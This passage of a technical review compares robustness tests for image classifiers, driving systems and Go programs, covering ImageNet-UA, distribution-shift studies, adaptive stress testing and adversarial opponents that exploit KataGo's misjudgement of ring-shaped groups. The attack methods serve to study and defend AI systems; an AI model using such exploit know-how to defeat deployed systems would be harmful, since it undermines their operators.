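Norm-bounded tests make pixel changes too small to turn a clear sky cloudy, but they could still help predict failures in cloudy weather if networks that resist small pixel changes also tend to resist changes in weather. A developer could then run the fast norm-bounded test often and the slower tests rarely. Researchers have looked for this link using artificial attacks, image generators and ordinary photographs from new sources. Some found it, while others found that networks more robust to small pixel changes were less robust to something else.

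### Why some robustness should carry over

There is a geometric reason to expect networks that pass norm-bounded tests to resist random noise too. Let $r$ be the ℓ2 distance from a seed to the nearest image that the network gets wrong. Noise with an ℓ2 norm below $r$ cannot cause a failure, and larger noise can do so only if enough of it points towards the failing images. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) therefore treats robustness to small worst-case perturbations as a proxy for robustness to some common kinds of image corruption.

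For a linear classifier with two labels, the link is exact. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every colour value, the part of it that points towards the decision boundary also has standard deviation $\sigma$, so

$$P(\text{failure}) = \Phi(-r/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the chance of failure is 16% when $r$ is 0.25 and 0.13% when $r$ is 0.75. In a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, this noise has a total length of about 97. A distance of less than 1 therefore determines how the classifier copes with changes more than a hundred times as large.

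This calculation only works for noise with no preferred direction. Fog lightens neighbouring pixels together, so it pushes pictures in particular directions, and the distance to the nearest failure in any direction may be a poor guide to how a model handles fog. Theory is little help in such cases. *Position* (2024) notes that when a defence resists one attack, researchers have little understanding of which other attacks it will resist. They have had to find out by testing the defence against those attacks.

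### ImageNet-UA and its two scores

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that a network's developers did not train it to resist. An early version of the paper and its October 2023 revision use different attacks and scores, so their numbers aren't comparable.

The early version used pictures from 100 ImageNet classes and eight attacks. Three limit the pixel change by its ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm (the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs). The others warp the picture, alter its JPEG-compressed form, or add fog, snow or a striped pattern called Gabor noise. All eight adapt to the network under test; the snow attack, for example, adjusts the snowflakes to make that network fail. The researchers trained 48 networks against these attacks at various strengths, then tested how well the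 protection carried over to other attacks.

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so raw accuracies would be misleading. The paper instead compares each network with the best that adversarial training can achieve against the same attack. For an attack $A$ at six strengths $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_6$, the score of a network $M$ is

$$\text{UAR}(A, M) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}.$$

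Unforeseen attack robustness (UAR) is a network's accuracy under an attack, expressed as a percentage of the best accuracy that a network of a standard design reaches after training against that attack. If a network averages 30% accuracy under fog and the best fog-trained networks average 60%, its UAR for fog is 50. The mUAR is the mean UAR over the six attacks other than ℓ∞ and ℓ2. One of those six, the ℓ1 attack, is also a norm-bounded pixel attack.

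Ordinary training gave an mUAR of 14.0, and training against ℓ2 perturbations raised it to 50.7, with substantial improvements for every attack except fog. This is strong evidence that robustness to bounded perturbations partly carries over to other attacks, because training included no attacks that warp images or add snow. Training against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations together took twice the computation and raised the mUAR only to 50.9.

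Stronger ℓ∞ training eventually had the opposite effect.

| ℓ∞ limit in training | UAR for the ℓ∞ attack | mUAR |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 32/255 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A developer who looked only at the ℓ∞ score would have chosen the second network, which does worse on the other attacks. The researchers think that training at large limits fits the network closely to ℓ∞ perturbations and worsens its performance on everything else. Both networks still score more than twice as high as an ordinarily trained network, so the ℓ∞ test correctly showed that adversarial training helps but was misleading about how much of it to use. The limit of 32/255 is eight times the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet, so few developers would train a network this way.

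The ℓ∞ score can miss improvements too. AugMix, a training method that mixes randomly altered copies of each picture, raised the mUAR of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2. Its UAR for the ℓ∞ attack rose only from 2.7 to 6.1, so both networks would have looked fragile on a norm-bounded test.

### The larger set of attacks in the revision

The 2023 revision has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new, and tests mainly with eight. Each attack is a function $A(x,\delta)$ that changes the image $x$ according to adjustable parameters $\delta$, and projected gradient descent searches for the worst $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon$. For instance, the "wood" attack overlays rings like those in a tree trunk and adjusts their shape. The bound applies to $\delta$, not the pixels, as in the latent searches described earlier.

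The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy under the eight main attacks at medium strength. A majority of four human raters chose the right label for 91.2% of the attacked pictures, compared with 95.4% of unaltered ones. The figure was lowest, at 80.2%, for "glitch", an attack that greys the picture and shifts its colours in horizontal bands.

The table gives results in per cent for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The ℓ∞ column shows accuracy under an ordinary PGD attack with a limit of 4/255. ConvNeXt and ViT are newer network designs than ResNet, and DINOv2 is a large model first trained on unlabelled pictures.

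| Network | Unaltered pictures | ℓ∞ attack | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training at 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training at 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ training at 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ training at 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
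| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

Kaufmann and colleagues found that ℓ∞ robustness and UA2 tend to rise together among adversarially trained networks, but the correlation is much weaker across all networks. ConvNeXt-V2-large misclassifies every image under the ℓ∞ attack, yet its UA2 is nearly twice that of the ResNet-50 with ℓ∞ training. A developer who rejected networks with no norm-bounded robustness would have rejected some that do better on UA2.

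These averages depend heavily on the JPEG attack, which is probably the closest of the eight to an ordinary pixel perturbation. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training because it gives a UA2 of 13.9, compared with 10.0 for ℓ∞ training. That advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack, under which the ℓ2-trained network scores 39.7% and the ℓ∞-trained one 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the ℓ2-trained network averages 10.2% and the ℓ∞-trained one 10.4%.

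Leaving out the JPEG attack also reverses the order of the two ConvNeXt networks. The adversarially trained one drops from 22.3% to 20.0%, and ConvNeXt-V2-large, which had ordinary training, rises from 19.2% to 21.9%. As with fault-class coverage, the result depends on what the testers chose to include. The adversarially trained network is better against snow and wood, and ConvNeXt-V2-large is better against warping, glitches, coloured polygons, pixelation and Gabor noise. The networks also differ in size and training data, so these differences can't be attributed to adversarial training alone.

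DINOv2 has the highest UA2, at 27.7%, but its accuracy of 15.3% under the ℓ∞ attack was too high because the attack's search missed some of its failures. When Kaufmann and colleagues tried two of AutoAttack's searches, DINOv2's accuracy dropped to 0.0%, while that of the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 dropped only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The UA2 attacks also rely on PGD, so a stronger search might lower DINOv2's UA2 as well.

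The revision doesn't settle whether very strong ℓ∞ training backfires, because its ResNet-50 training went only up to 8/255. UA2 was still rising, from 7.9% at 4/255 to 10.0% at 8/255.

### Random damage and worst-case damage

A network can become more robust to the worst version of a change while becoming less accurate on a typical version. Kaufmann and colleagues tested for this by running the same eight attacks without optimisation, so that the snow or the rings appeared at random. They also used ImageNet-C, a standard set of pictures with artificial noise, blur, fog and other damage. Its scores measure error relative to an old reference network, so lower is better.

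| Training of the ResNet-50 | Accuracy, random version | Accuracy, worst-case version | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2 | 1.6 | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 59.1 | 3.5 | 65.7 |
| DeepAugment | 60.2 | 3.0 | 61.1 |
| ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 40.6 | 10.0 | 85.1 |
| ℓ2 at 5 | 43.2 | 13.9 | 89.0 |

The adversarially trained networks do best on the worst-case versions and worst on everything random. A good norm-bounded score here is therefore a good sign for a developer concerned about attackers, but a bad sign for one concerned about random changes such as weather.

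However, part of the difference comes from accuracy on unaltered pictures. The ℓ2-trained network gets only 56.1% of these right, and random damage lowers its accuracy by 12.9 percentage points. The ordinary network starts at 76.1% and loses 20.9 points. Adversarial training made the network less sensitive to random damage, but it still ended up behind because it started so much lower.

The benchmark also shows how much adaptation matters. In one comparison, average accuracy was 74.1% after a randomised search with 1,000 tries per picture and 7.2% after the gradient search. Both searches could choose from the same altered pictures, so the gap comes entirely from how they searched.

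### Coarse and fine changes

The 2020 generator experiments by Dunn and colleagues test more directly which changes adversarial training helps with. The table shows the average perturbation size needed to make the classifier give a chosen wrong label, so a larger number means a more robust classifier. The first six layers of the generator control coarse features, and the last six control fine texture.

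| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, trained against ℓ2 perturbations | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet50, trained against ℓ∞ perturbations | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| EfficientNet-B4, ordinary training | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet50, ordinary training | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The three ResNet50 networks are the fairest to compare because they share a design. Adversarial training made ResNet50 14 to 19 times as robust to changes in the last six layers, but only about a third as robust to changes in the first six. (One sentence in the paper calls the robust networks' last-layer values "lower", but they are higher in the table and in the rest of the argument.) EfficientNet matched the robust networks in the middle layers without adversarial training, so a better ordinary network can gain some of the same protection.

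Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks rely mainly on texture. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore texture, so it has to rely on coarse features, some of which are no more reliable than texture. A network that recognises a ship by the sea around it will fail when the sea changes, even if it handles noise well.

The robust networks are also about 20 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures, which might make them easier to push into an error. Lower accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because it would make them more fragile in the late layers too. The pattern may not hold on easier tasks, since adversarial training on MNIST made no difference to robustness against coarse changes.

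The values are upper limits because the search didn't find the smallest perturbations. A search over all the layers can also choose to change only the middle six, so the smallest perturbation over all layers can't be larger than the smallest one over the middle six. Yet for three of the four classifiers, the average for all layers is well above the average for the middle six. The search worked the same way for every classifier, so a gap as wide as 89 against 33 probably reflects a real difference, but a gap like 33 against 29 may not.

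Yin and others had reported a similar pattern in 2019 for artificial damage that doesn't depend on what is in the picture. According to Dunn and colleagues, networks that resist pixel perturbations were less robust to fog and other damage concentrated in the low frequencies. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across the picture, as fog or a smooth shadow does, and high-frequency patterns change from one pixel to the next.

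Low frequencies carry most of the contrast in a natural photograph, so a small perturbation can drown out the fine detail but barely affects the broad pattern of light and dark. A network that learns to withstand such perturbations is likely to rely on the broad pattern, which fog disturbs. This would also explain why fog was the only attack in the early ImageNet-UA experiments that ℓ2 training didn't help much against.

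### Photographs from a new source

Artificial fog and generated pictures only approximate the images a deployed system will encounter. For a more realistic test, researchers collect new photographs of the same classes. ImageNetV2, for example, is a second test set for ImageNet, and almost every network is less accurate on it than on the original.

Networks that do well on the original pictures usually do well on the new ones too, so a fair comparison has to allow for ordinary accuracy. Taori and others proposed a way to do this in 2020, which *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) explains. First convert each accuracy $a$ to $\text{logit}(a) = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Over many networks, the converted accuracies on the old and new pictures then fall close to a straight line with some slope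 $m$ and intercept $c$. A network's effective robustness is how far it lies above that line:

$$\text{effective robustness} = a_{\text{new}} - \text{logit}^{-1}\big(m \cdot \text{logit}(a_{\text{old}}) + c\big).$$

Suppose the slope is 1 and the intercept −0.5. A network with 76% accuracy on the old pictures should then get about 66% on the new ones, and a network with 56% should get about 44%. If the second network gets 45%, its effective robustness is slightly positive, although it is far less accurate than the first on both sets. The line comes from a large collection of models, which *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) puts at over two hundred, ranging from vision transformers to nearest-neighbour classifiers.

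*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) examined networks that were pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on another dataset. Accuracy under norm-bounded adversarial attack was a weak predictor of accuracy on shifted data, and it added almost no information once ordinary accuracy was known. It was informative about accuracy on artificial corruptions, which fits the geometric argument about noise. But the paper also reports that artificial corruptions are only marginally useful for predicting how a network handles natural shifts.

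Ordinary accuracy doesn't always predict robustness either. *Models Out of Line* (2022) compared many networks and kinds of shift and found no single measure that predicts robustness in every case. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) explains one reason the linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift can fail. The relationship holds when the shift doesn't depend on the networks being tested, but an adversary who knows the networks picks the direction in which each one is weak. Two networks with the same ordinary accuracy can then have very different accuracy under attack.

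*Accuracy on the Line* found that accuracy under random pixel noise on CIFAR-10 also departs from the linear trend. It suggests this may be because the noise is equally strong in every direction, while natural images vary more in some directions than others. The correlation was substantially higher when the noise had the same covariance as the images, so that neighbouring pixels varied together. How well one score predicts another therefore depends on the structure of the change as well as its size.

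### A strong correlation and a reversal

The largest study of adversarially trained networks, *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), appears at first to contradict much of this. It evaluated 706 networks under 23 shifts in the pictures and six shifts in the type of attack. Robustness on the usual test pictures had a strong linear relationship, which the paper describes as almost perfect, with robustness under many of the shifts. RobustBench had found such a trend before, but only for three shifts and 39 networks of two related designs.

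Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measure different things. For the 23 shifts in the pictures, *OODRobustBench* still uses adversarial attacks, but on pictures from a different source, to test whether a network that withstands small perturbations on familiar photographs also withstands them on unfamiliar ones. Dunn and colleagues tested whether such a network withstands a different kind of change, and a network can easily pass the first test but fail the second.

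Robustness can also fall sharply on new pictures even when the correlation is strong. If every network lost exactly half its robust accuracy, the correlation would be perfect, but a network at 70% would drop to 35%. Li and colleagues found that robustness falls severely under distribution shift.

Even when two studies measure the same thing, two robustness scores can correlate across many networks but rank the most robust ones in opposite orders. In the early ImageNet-UA results, the ordinary ResNet-50 has a UAR of 2.7 for the ℓ∞ attack and an mUAR of 13.2. The network adversarially trained at 4/255 has 72.1 and 42.3, and the one trained at 32/255 has 88.1 and 31.8. The correlation over these three networks is 0.86, although the two scores rank the top two networks differently. It is high because mUAR rises much more from the first network to the second than it falls from the second to the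 third.

A reversal would be even harder to see in a bigger collection, because most developers train at the standard limits and few networks would lie in the range where it occurs. The correlation still helps distinguish fragile networks from robust ones. But a trend fitted to hundreds of weaker networks is poor evidence for choosing between the top two entries on a leaderboard.

Networks can also be more robust to unforeseen attacks than the trend predicts. Li and colleagues found training schemes that greatly increased this robustness while keeping high robustness to the usual attack. The ImageNet-UA revision includes a possible example on CIFAR-10. Adding PixMix, which blends training pictures with fractals and other patterns, to ℓ∞ training at 8/255 raised UA2 from 41.4% to 47.4%. Such networks weaken the link between the two scores because their extra robustness comes from something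 other than norm-bounded training.

### Newer models

There is little evidence on whether these findings hold for the vision models of 2025 and 2026. In *TWINFUZZ*, which describes a test generator presented at a 2026 conference, Dai, Mo and colleagues argue that training on a fixed attack such as PGD gives a network plenty of robustness to the attacks used in training but not much to unseen or stronger ones. Their largest classifier is ViT-Base, a design from 2020. The other attacks in their comparisons include DeepFool and two variants of the iterated gradient attack, all of which look for small pixel changes. These comparisons test whether protection against one method of finding small perturbations carries over to other methods, so they can't show whether a robust network copes with a new background.

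TWINFUZZ also discards tests whose structural similarity to the original is too low. Retraining on the remaining tests may well make a network more robust to other faint perturbations, but these tests leave out most of the coarse changes that Dunn and colleagues found robust networks were more fragile to.

The formula for effective robustness assumes that ImageNet is the familiar data for every model, which is a problem for models trained on pictures and text from across the web. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* fits separate lines for networks trained on ImageNet and on the web collection YFCC, so a network can appear unusually robust merely because the tester compared it with the wrong line. Web-scale training data may also already contain many kinds of fog, blur and noise, which would make the corruptions in older tests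 less new to these models.

In 2025, researchers tested models including GPT-4o and Gemini on six new distortions that were unlikely to appear even in web-scale collections. The distortions were hard for many of the models, but the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers, a large advance on the networks in the earlier experiments. This result doesn't show whether the models can withstand small worst-case perturbations. DINOv2's fall from 15.3% to 0.0% shows that a model can be very good with strange pictures and still have no norm-bounded robustness.

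## Driving systems and game-playing agents

A test of an image classifier checks a single output, but a driving system steers many times a second, and each command changes the next camera image. A wrong output on one frame may do no harm if the system corrects it on later frames, while a long series of outputs that all look acceptable can take the car off the road. Similarly, one poor move by a program playing a board game may not affect the result, while a plan that looks sound for 200 moves can lead to a loss.

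### How small errors add up

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 km/h, so that it covers 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds. If its front wheels stay turned 1° too far to the left, it follows a gentle curve. After a distance $s$, it has moved sideways by about

$$y \approx \frac{s^2 \tan \delta}{2L},$$

where $\delta$ is the steering error and $L$ is the distance between the axles. With $L$ at 2.7 metres, $y$ is about 1.6 metres, enough to take the car out of its lane. If the error instead alternates between 1° left and 1° right on successive frames, the car hardly leaves its line. The average size of the error is 1° in both cases, so it can't tell a tester which car will crash.

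### Checking single images or letting the network drive

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, measured how often the difference between offline and online testing matters. In offline testing, the tester shows the network a recorded sequence of pictures and compares each steering angle it outputs with a reference. In online testing, the network steers a simulated car, so its outputs determine the next picture.

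Three public steering networks were tested in 90 simulated scenarios that varied the weather, road shape, speed and other conditions. A network failed offline if its average steering error was at least 2.5°, and online if the car strayed more than about a metre from the centre of its lane.

| Network | Passed both | Failed offline only | Failed online only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 1 | 40 | 36 |
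| Chauffeur | 18 | 0 | 57 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 1 | 53 | 23 |

Offline testing missed 53% of the online failures for Autumn, 70% for Komanda and 79% for Chauffeur. Only two scenarios failed offline but not online, both close to the thresholds and on short roads. In one scenario, the steering error on every image was below 1°, but the car still strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. To save simulation time, Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions in which offline results could replace online ones. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, their best rule for predicting when the two would agree was right 71% of the time.

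The offline threshold may have been too lenient. Ul Haq and colleagues set it at 2.5°, the error they say would move a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is correct if the car travels in a straight line 2.5° off course, but if the angle refers to the front wheels, the formula above gives about four metres sideways. However, they say that halving the threshold changes the counts but not the conclusion.

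In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) replicated an earlier version of this study and disagreed with it on this point. They objected that the reference angles came from the simulator's autopilot, which follows a different path from the network and so encounters different images. They also objected to averaging the error over a whole drive. If the error is 0.5° for 57 seconds and 12° for the last three, the average is about 1.1°, and the network passes the offline test even though the car has driven off the road.

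Stocco and colleagues instead examined only the images just before each failure, and took the reference steering angle from the most similar labelled image in the training data. They did this both in a simulator and with a small radio-controlled car. Offline and online tests then mostly agreed, with few false alarms and few misses, and the offline errors visibly built up in most sequences that led to a failure.

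This is good evidence that single-image errors can explain a crash, but weaker evidence that single-image tests can replace driving, because a tester can get the images from just before a failure only by letting the network drive. Neither study used norm-bounded perturbations, but a norm-bounded test that checks frames separately has the same limitation.

Testers can also alter the camera images while the car is driving. Stocco's (2026) lecture slides, *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, present a tool that applies 33 kinds of change, such as motion blur, at five intensities. In one simulator, the most harmful change lowered the rate of successful drives by 76%. The changes are fixed in advance, so this test combines closed-loop driving with perturbations that don't adapt to the network.

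### Searching for scenarios and likely crashes

An adaptive test generator for driving systems changes the scenario instead of the pixels. A set of numbers describes the road, the weather and the other traffic, and a simulator runs the drive and scores how close the car came to a crash. A search method, such as a genetic algorithm, then alters the most dangerous scenarios and tries again. Each attempt is slow, since a scenario in the experiments by Ul Haq and colleagues took up to 20–30 minutes. One 2026 method in Stocco's slides saves time by extracting a near miss from a drive that ended safely and altering that part.

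Adapting tests to the driving system doesn't always find failures better than random search does. An earlier study found that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, improved the search for driving failures. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the study in *Reinforcement learning for online testing of autonomous driving systems* and found that the method did no better than generating scenarios at random. One problem was that the learning algorithm had to divide a continuous situation into a limited number of categories. A redesigned version outperformed random search.

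Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way for a system to fail. At each step $t$, the search chooses what the surroundings do, such as how a pedestrian moves or how far off a sensor reading is. If $a_t$ is that choice and $s_t$ is the situation at the time, the aim is

$$\max_{a_1, \dots, a_T} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that} \quad s_T \in E,$$

where $E$ is the set of situations that count as failures. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) gives collisions and near misses as examples.

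Suppose two sequences of ten steps both end in a collision. In one, every step has a probability of 0.9, so the whole sequence has a probability of 0.35. In the other, nine steps have a probability of 0.99 and one has a probability of 0.001, so the whole sequence has a probability of 0.0009. The search ranks the sequence of ten slightly unusual steps above the one with a single very unlikely step, so it is well suited to finding failures that build up gradually.

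The search maximises a reward to which each step adds the logarithm of its probability, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. As *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) explains, a run that ends without a failure also incurs a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from a failure. This penalty guides the search towards failures before it has found any.

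Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that a search rewarded for likely steps may learn to choose only ordinary behaviour and never reach a failure. A distance penalty helps, but testers can't always devise a good one. Using Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for problems in which rewards give little guidance, they found failures without such a penalty in a simulation of a pedestrian crossing in front of a car. Other reinforcement learning methods found no failures in some of the same scenarios.

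Adaptive stress testing uses a probability model in place of the norm limit ε used in pixel tests, so a large change is acceptable if it is likely enough. The oracle is also simpler, because the simulator can detect a collision without relying on a seed input's label. But a collision doesn't always reveal a fault in the driving system, since a pedestrian may step out too late for any driver to stop. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) lists a tighter definition of failure as future work, along with more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians.

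*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes applying the method to a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the developers, and the results contributed to the system's certification.

### What the simulator gets wrong

All these searches find failures in a simulator, and some of those failures may not happen on a road. Ul Haq and colleagues checked this by pairing simulated drives with stretches of real driving that had similar steering angles. A network's average error on the simulated pictures was within 2.5° of its error on the real ones in about 96% of pairs for Autumn and 97% for Komanda, but in only 66% for Chauffeur. Whenever Chauffeur's errors differed by more than that, the larger error was on the simulated pictures, so a tester would probably report failures that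 real pictures wouldn't cause. The real recordings contained only sunny weather, so the check doesn't cover the snow, rain and fog that the simulator added in the main experiment.

Stocco and colleagues objected that pictures with similar steering angles can look quite different. They used a neural network to make the simulated pictures look more realistic, and the errors on simulated and real pictures were then statistically indistinguishable in many cases. A later study of this technique, included in Stocco's slides, found that its benefit varied with the task and that standard measures of picture quality didn't consistently match the driving system's behaviour. More realistic pictures also don't correct mistakes in the simulated physics or in how other simulated road users behave.

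Another check is to repeat the search in a different simulator, as *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) did for a pedestrian-detection system. Stocco's slides describe a 2026 study that built this check into the search. About 99% of the failures were valid when the search used two simulators, compared with 62% and 46% when it used each one alone. Two simulators can share an unrealistic assumption, so their agreement doesn't prove that a failure would occur on a road.

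### Two extra stones

Realism is not a problem in Go because the simulated game is the real game. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. Researchers have tested KataGo, a program much stronger than any human player, both with small changes to a position and with an opponent trained to beat it. These studies come closest in this field to comparing norm-bounded tests with adaptive generators.

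KataGo's neural network estimates each player's chance of winning and suggests moves. The program then examines possible continuations, called visits or simulations, before it chooses a move.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, added one or two "meaningless" stones to positions from recorded games. These stones should affect neither the best move nor the chance of winning. This is a norm-bounded test that counts added stones instead of measuring pixel changes, and it also requires that the stones not matter.

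Checking that condition requires an oracle, and no person plays well enough to be one. Lan and colleagues used KataGo itself with 800 simulations per move. They counted a stone as meaningless if it changed the oracle's estimate of the chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points. They counted an altered position as a failure if the program under test had chosen well in the original position but now chose a move that lowered the chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points.

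Each game yielded about 600,000 altered positions, too many to check with the slow examiner. The search therefore ran the faster program under test first, discarded over 99% of the candidates, and used the examiner only on the rest. The search adapted to the program's responses without needing gradients.

With either one or 25 simulations per move, KataGo made a losing move in at least one altered position from each of 19 games. With 50 simulations, it did so in 13 of the games (68%). Because there were so few games, the true rate at 50 simulations could be anywhere from about 43% to 87%. The paper's abstract gives 58% for losing moves, but the detailed results give that figure for wrong estimates of the chance of winning.

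Lan and colleagues asked three amateur players to check 100 of the examples. The players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and agreed about the rest after more thought. They could confirm all the losing moves that the network made without search, but only 70% of those it made with search. The remaining 30% may well be real failures, but only the examiner's judgement supports this.

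Many failures occurred because the network relied too heavily on the most recent move. When Lan and colleagues averaged the network's suggestions over two orderings of the same moves, the success rate of the one-stone test fell from 84% to 58%.

### An opponent trained to win

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could make any legal move but couldn't edit the board, and it could query KataGo but couldn't see its internal parameters. It learned to beat KataGo without imitating it, because it trained only on its own moves.

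The opponent first learned to trick KataGo, which was playing without search, into ending the game too early. It won 99.9% of games, but only under a computer Go scoring rule that doesn't remove stones a person would treat as already lost. Lan and colleagues objected that KataGo would win these games under realistic scoring. Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick and trained another opponent, which found a much more serious fault.

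The new opponent leads KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It still loses to amateur players, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing well.

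| | Lan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted change | One or two stones added to a recorded position | Any legal moves over a whole game |
| Oracle | KataGo with 800 simulations, with a sample checked by amateurs | The rules of the game |
| Success | A losing move in 68% of games at 50 simulations | 97.3% of games won at 4,096 visits |
| Main fault found | Reliance on the latest move | Misjudging ring-shaped groups |

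The success rates measure different things. Lan and colleagues needed one bad answer among hundreds of thousands of altered positions, while the trained opponent had to reach a bad position through legal play and then win. The two studies also used very different search settings for KataGo, and Lan and colleagues used at most 50 simulations in this experiment.

Two added stones can't build a large ring in an ordinary position, so the small test would miss this fault unless a seed position already contained most of a ring. Even then, an examiner with 800 simulations would probably accept the wrong answer as correct, because KataGo often misjudges rings even at 10 million visits. The trained opponent's most important advantage may be that its success is measured by the final result of a game, which doesn't depend on KataGo's judgement.

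A test that changes only one or two stones shows more directly what caused an error. It can also start from thousands of positions, while a trained opponent tends to repeat whatever strategy wins. Wang and colleagues, for example, discovered the ring exploit only after blocking the early-ending trick.

They also criticised the stone-adding test because the altered move history implies that KataGo had just chosen a poor move. An attacker who could force KataGo's moves could make it resign. This objection is strong if the test is meant to model an attacker, but weaker if it is meant to check whether KataGo can judge any legal position. But the reliance on the latest move suggests that some of these failures come from the artificial history and would be rare in actual play.

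A Go expert on the team learned from the game records how to exploit the ring fault, then beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games without help from a computer. Unlike the unexplained failures of EfficientNet, this fault is simple enough for a person to describe and reproduce.

### New opponents after each defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training it against the exploit by starting about 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a retrained network at 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, so rerunning only the original test would have missed the remaining fault.

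*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One defence alternated between training KataGo and its opponent for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how newly trained opponents did. One result, 27% at 65,536 visits, comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

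| Defence | Opponent's strategy | KataGo's visits per move | Games the opponent won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, opponent from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
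| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift strategy, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The other opponents all exploited a different fault, using rings that varied in size, position or the stones inside them. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo on some of them didn't reliably help it against others.

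The defences helped against the separately trained opponent, which almost never won once the nine-round network searched 4,096 positions per move. At that setting, undefended KataGo had lost nearly every game to the original ring opponent. But the new opponent beat the nine-round network at 512 positions per move, which is already superhuman, and training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train that network. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed opponent took little computation, and they suggest that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. In their nine-round procedure, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them.

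None of these studies tested whether training KataGo on positions with extra stones protects it against a trained opponent, or whether training against such an opponent protects it on those positions. Such a test would match the transfer test on image classifiers. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still listed KataGo's vulnerability to trained opponents among the known weaknesses of this kind of program, but it cited the earlier attacks and didn't run new ones.

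## Language models

A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Testers can't add 1/255 to a word as they can to a pixel value, so researchers limit the size of a change in other ways. The correct output is also harder to define than for a picture with one right label, because a chatbot can answer a question well in many wordings, and some of its faults appear only over a whole conversation.

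### What replaces the pixel norm

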